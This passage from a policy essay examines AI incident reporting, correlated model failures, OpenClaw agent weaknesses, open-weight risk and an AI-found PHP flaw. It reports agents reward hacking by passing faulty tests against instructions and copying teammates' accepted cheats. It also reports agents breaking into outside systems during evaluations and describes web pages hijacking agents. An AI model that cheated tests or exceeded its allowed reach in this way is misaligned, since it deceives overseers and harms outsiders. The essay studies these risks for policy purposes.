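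Companies worry that reports will expose trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company almost no harm, and that companies can give sensitive details to the government in confidence. This answers the objection for routine disclosures, but competitors gain most from lessons they don't already know. A company can often describe a failure and how to test for it without revealing how it trained its model. For example, another developer could check its own model for calculator hacking without seeing OpenAI's code.

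Privacy is a bigger obstacle to sharing failures for chatbots than for aircraft, because the best evidence of a chatbot failure may be a very private conversation. Removing names may not protect the user. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. An invented conversation that reproduces the fault would often be enough to warn other developers, but investigators of a death will probably need the original, and they should be able to obtain it without publishing it.

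The fear of liability is harder to address. A company that reports a near miss gives future claimants evidence that it knew about the danger. Lawmakers could bar courts from using the report itself while leaving the underlying records available to victims. Protecting those records too would probably make reports more candid, but it would also make it harder for people who deserve compensation to get it. Aviation avoids part of this conflict because its protection doesn't cover accidents.

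Detailed reports may also teach attackers new methods. Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning those who can repair a weakness before announcing it, as security researchers commonly do. This works well if developers can fix the fault within weeks. A trick that works on many models may have no quick fix. In that case, the public announcement should describe the kind of harm possible but omit the method. Keeping all weaknesses secret would leave other developers exposed to attackers who discovered them independently.

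Finally, too many reports can make the important ones harder to find. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it as regulators learn, partly because broad criteria have overwhelmed some earlier systems. They also cite an estimate that compulsory reporting of American cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Their advice is sensible for compulsory reports, but a regulator that hears only about deaths and disasters will learn of most dangers late. A voluntary channel for reporting near misses would help regulators learn of dangers sooner.

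### What developers disclose about use

OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of distress, as well as rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These figures are valuable because they relate the number of problems to total use, which an incident database can't do. But OpenAI chose what to measure, and outsiders can't repeat the calculations.

Such figures are rare. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In December 2025 the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some of the criteria. Companies were especially secretive about how people used their models and what effects that use had.

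The policies that Sidhu and colleagues examined were often vague too. Six of the 11 developers clearly described monitoring their models' output, while the other five made only general or ambiguous commitments. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly described ways to trace or monitor what their models produce when other companies use them. Some developers may do more than they publish, but their customers and competitors can't easily find out.

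The new state laws will not provide the missing figures on use. New York's law requires a developer that releases a frontier model to publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. New York borrowed this requirement from California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The required disclosures do not include the number of users or what they do with the model. A state could therefore receive ten incident reports about a model without knowing whether people had used it a million times or a billion.

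## Whether failures stay local when agents and open models spread

Permissive deployment is easiest to defend when failures are small and separate. Failures may not stay separate if products share a model, if AI agents copy one another's behaviour, or if criminals can use a published model that nobody can withdraw. For example, incident reports about ten products may describe a single fault if all ten run on the same model.

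### Many products, few models

Suppose ten companies deploy AI products that each fail on 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same case is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If one shared fault causes all the failures, all ten products fail together on 1% of cases.

When products share a fault, the main change is in who is affected, not in the number of failures. Suppose a million people each use ten products once, and each product fails 1% of the time. There will be about 100,000 failures whether or not the fault is shared. If the failures are independent, they will affect about 96,000 people, nearly all of whom will have trouble with only one product and could switch to another. If the fault is shared, about 10,000 people will have trouble with all ten.

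A shared fault is also harder to notice. A hospital that checks one product's answers against another's will catch almost every independent error, because the two answers will usually differ, but it will miss the errors both products share. However, a developer who finds a shared fault may be able to repair all ten products at once.

Researchers call this dependence on the same system algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can make decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Suppose two employers each hire one person from a large pool. Their own recruiters pick a suitable person 75% of the time and rarely choose the same one, so the employers make 1.5 suitable hires on average. An algorithm's first choice is suitable 80% of the time and its second choice 65%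 of the time. If both employers use it, one gets the first choice and the other gets the second, for an average of 1.45 suitable hires.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much systems' failures overlap by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, chance alone would lead both to refuse the same 1%. If both refuse the same 4%, the ratio is four. In tests on three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often.

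Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on how similar failures were. Training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged model consistently produced more similar failures than retraining the model itself. Apps built on the same model therefore don't necessarily fail in the same ways. But many chatbot products only add written instructions to an unchanged model, so their faults probably overlap a lot.

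### Do different companies' models fail differently?

Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply about 80% of the market for foundation models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The paper also notes that each company offers several model families and that most app developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups should work well when a provider's servers go down, because the failure is obvious, but they won't help with a fluent wrong answer, since nobody will know to switch and the backup may give the same answer.

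In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

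Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a direct link between the models. A customer who bought both as a safeguard against errors would have gained almost no protection on those questions.

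Errors in the benchmark's answer key may explain some of this agreement. If the key is wrong, two good models will give the same correct answer and the leaderboard will count both as wrong. Good models make fewer real errors, so errors in the key would account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 employers each use a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, whereas independent random choices would have excluded only 0.3% (0.75^20). Part of that gap is reasonable, since some applicants were unsuited to the job. In the same experiments, the researchers also found that AI judges overrate less accurate models because the judges share some of those models' mistakes. This is a concern for any developer that uses one model to count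 another's failures, as OpenAI does.

Models from different companies also seem to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the models' shared bias, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weak models from the same company. Buying from more providers would therefore not remove the main cause of joint failure, though it's unclear whether this result holds outside finance.

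The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes widely used models as single points of failure for health care, finance and education. Supporters of permissive deployment can answer that people will notice a fault in a popular model sooner and that its developer can fix it for everyone. That is a fair reply for visible faults, and Waymo's quick restrictions on its whole fleet are an example. It is weaker for silent faults, because comparing products is one of the easiest ways to find them, and comparison works only if the products fail differently.

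### What OpenClaw's users revealed

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A program called a gateway receives each message, adds the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and passes everything to a language model, which can then run commands on the computer. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and spread quickly.

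Its designers assumed the gateway would accept connections only from the user's own machine. Many users put it on the public internet, deliberately or by setting it up badly. In late March 2026, checks found more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, and attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws, according to *ASTELD* (2026). A laboratory test of the intended setup would have missed this, because the danger came from how people installed the software.

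Users can also add "skills", small extensions that other people write. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability. If the skills people install are typical, someone who adds five has a 78% chance of installing at least one vulnerable skill (1 − 0.74^5). The paper also cites a report by Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an agent while its owner was simply browsing.

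These weaknesses can affect people who never chose to use an agent. An agent that reads its owner's messages can see what friends and colleagues wrote, and if hijacked, it might write to them in the owner's name. But the figures count weaknesses rather than break-ins, so they don't measure how many outsiders were harmed.

OpenClaw's users also produced a lot of safety knowledge. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues about OpenClaw, and found 543 suggested remedies in the 162 posts and 180 issues that raised real security concerns. Few companies could pay for so many testers with such varied computers.

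Getting a fix installed is much harder than suggesting one, because each OpenClaw owner has to update a separate copy, and the owners most at risk may be the least likely to read security discussions. The problem extends beyond OpenClaw, because companies often base their private agents on open-source ones or copy their code outright, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). A flaw in the original may survive in products that look unrelated, and each company then has to find and fix it separately.

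### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pass on bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report a task they could not complete, so any agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

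Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this mostly to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

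Cheats that were caught still influenced agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

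This behaviour makes failure rates for single agents a poor guide to how often teams fail. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of cheating on its own. On average one will cheat, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. The average number of cheaters rises to about 60 if the system accepts that cheat, all the other agents see it, and 94% of them copy it. This is an extreme case, since real agents may see only part of each other's work.

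Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends a lot on the task.

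The results also varied between models, and about 80% of the agents ran on just one, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies more may depend on the setting. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem contained a faulty test, so the figures don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

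Vaid found this kind of failure in a laboratory, without exposing customers to it. Critics of wide deployment can reasonably say that developers who test one agent at a time will miss it. But developers could run similar tests before releasing teams of agents, and could have hidden tests check each piece of work before the system labels it accepted.

### Tests that reached outsiders

Agents can harm outsiders even before their release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The same month, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test run by AISI, which says no harm resulted.

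Supporters of permissive deployment can fairly say that rules requiring approval before release would not have prevented either event. Critics can reply that organisations which struggle to contain agents in their own tests are poorly placed to promise to control millions of customers' agents. Both events strengthen the case for extending supervision to testing, by limiting what agents can reach and requiring organisations to tell any outsiders their agents affect.

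### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a private computer, where the developer can't monitor their use, ban a user or install a better safeguard. The release can't be undone, because deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies. Only one developer needs to be optimistic enough to publish.

People who have a model's weights can also often reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

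Published weights allow safety research such as Vaid's test of whether an accepted cheat registers inside a model as permission to cheat. Vaid read the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and scored it on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant an explicit statement that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 when the input showed an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it showed the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak support for the idea. Kim and colleagues also used open models to test whether a shared basic design leads to shared mistakes, because companies often keep the designs of closed models private.

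Open models also have benefits outside research. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model after the hospital has tested it. This stability helps safety because an update can break a system that worked, but it also means a faulty version may stay in use for years.

### Measuring marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open model is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. To measure it, testers give some people the new model and others the best tools already available, such as search engines, older open models and closed models with their safeguards working, and see how much more the first group can do. They then estimate how many people would attempt the harm and how much damage each success would cause.

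Suppose 1,000 criminals attempt a certain cyberattack, and 2% succeed with existing tools. If a new open model would raise this to 5%, its release adds 30 successful attacks. If a rival's open model has already raised the rate to 4.5%, the release adds only five. If defenders also use the new model to prevent ten attacks, its release in this second case results in five fewer successful attacks overall.

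Judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, can make a series of releases look safer than it is. If ten developers in turn each raise the success rate of attacks by 0.3 percentage points, each can truthfully say that its model adds only three successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, but together they raise the rate from 2% to 5%. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point, as well as with the latest rival, would show the total increase.

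*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open models had advanced so far that restricting closed ones hardly mattered. AISI's tests partly support this argument. GLM-5.2 performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025. But the closed models it matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

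By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can get the same abilities without safeguards.

Price also affects the risk. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable in these simulations, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a closed model.

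### The PHP flaws

PHP, a programming language, helps run about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. When PHP ran out of memory or hit a fatal error at the wrong moment, it could leave behind damaged or outdated data and later treat it as valid.

The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and ordinary use on most of the web had not exposed them. A developer found the first signs in 2024 while fixing a problem from a security audit, but nobody could show how to exploit the flaws at the time. The security team disagreed about how to fix them without breaking other software, and the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a "structural failure".

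AI then helped several teams show how serious the problem was. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Within two weeks, the Google-owned security company Wiz reported further attack methods. CNN's *Websites shut down globally after AI finds cybersecurity flaw* quotes Wiz's estimate that one researcher with AI had done in a week what would previously have taken a top team months. Wiz was judging its own work, but the speed with which three teams reached the same fault is strong evidence that AI had made it easier to find.

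PHP's developers needed ten weeks to produce the fixes, which they planned to publish together with details of the flaws. But word leaked on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post, leaked screenshots of an attack tool and a security firm's public confirmation that the flaws were real. The team released the fixes a day early. Attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak, since Amazon had detected an attempt against one of its decoy systems on 17 October, according to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*.

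The alarm caused considerable disruption. According to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026), the US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the foundation behind Wikipedia were among those that took services offline, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026). Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

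About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts concluded that people had exaggerated the threat. Attackers had to adapt the method to each server, which was difficult, and many of the circulating attack programs didn't work. But the shutdowns and quick repairs may also have prevented break-ins, and some break-ins may not have been discovered yet.

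PHP is a monoculture, so one fault endangered most of the web at once. Shared parts also helped with the repair. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the company protected more than six million websites from one place and wrote its own fixes for eight old PHP versions that had no official fix. Websites without such a host were in a worse position. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

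The programmer Sebastian Bergmann noticed that both flaws broke the same rule: once PHP has finished with a request, nothing that remains should point to that request's memory. An automatic check for this rule helped reveal another critical flaw, which PHP's developers fixed on 19 November (Bergmann, 2026, *The wrong crash*).

### How much time defenders have

The security firm Hacktron tested whether AI models could adapt a working PHP attack to a different, isolated server. Two closed models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded within about six hours. Three open-weight models failed after more than 18 hours each. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* suggests that this gap may be one reason there were so few break-ins, since criminals can use open models freely but risk being detected on closed ones. The test was small and had only one target, but it supports the idea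 that open models' lag behind closed ones gives defenders some protection.

If the lag holds, an open model could carry out the same attack six to seven months after the first closed one. If somebody found the fault on the first day, the PHP team's ten weeks of work would leave about four months to install the fix. Installation can take far longer, and a website that still runs software whose support ended years ago is unlikely to update it that quickly.

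Publishing a fix can also shorten the time defenders have, because it shows attackers where the fault was. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For faults like these, defenders have only the time between a fix's publication and its installation, no matter how far open models lag behind closed ones.

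Supporters of wide access can read the PHP case as a success, because researchers using AI found a serious weakness that had gone unnoticed through years of use, and the web became safer with few known break-ins. Supporters would add that more people with good models will find more such flaws. Critics can point to the public services that went offline, the old servers that may never be fixed, and the prospect that open models will soon make such attacks easy.

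The case is weaker evidence for open weights than for access in general. The researchers who found the full danger used closed models, and those at Calif got access through an OpenAI programme that vetted its users. They could then give PHP's developers ten weeks' private warning. This is closer to supervised experimentation than to permissive release, though vetting excludes capable people a company doesn't know or trust.

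The PHP team's main difficulty was a lack of people and procedures, which more access would also not have solved. Its developers had seen the first signs of the fault two years earlier but could not finish a repair. The foundation that pays for much of the work had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. AI also gave the team more false alarms. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.
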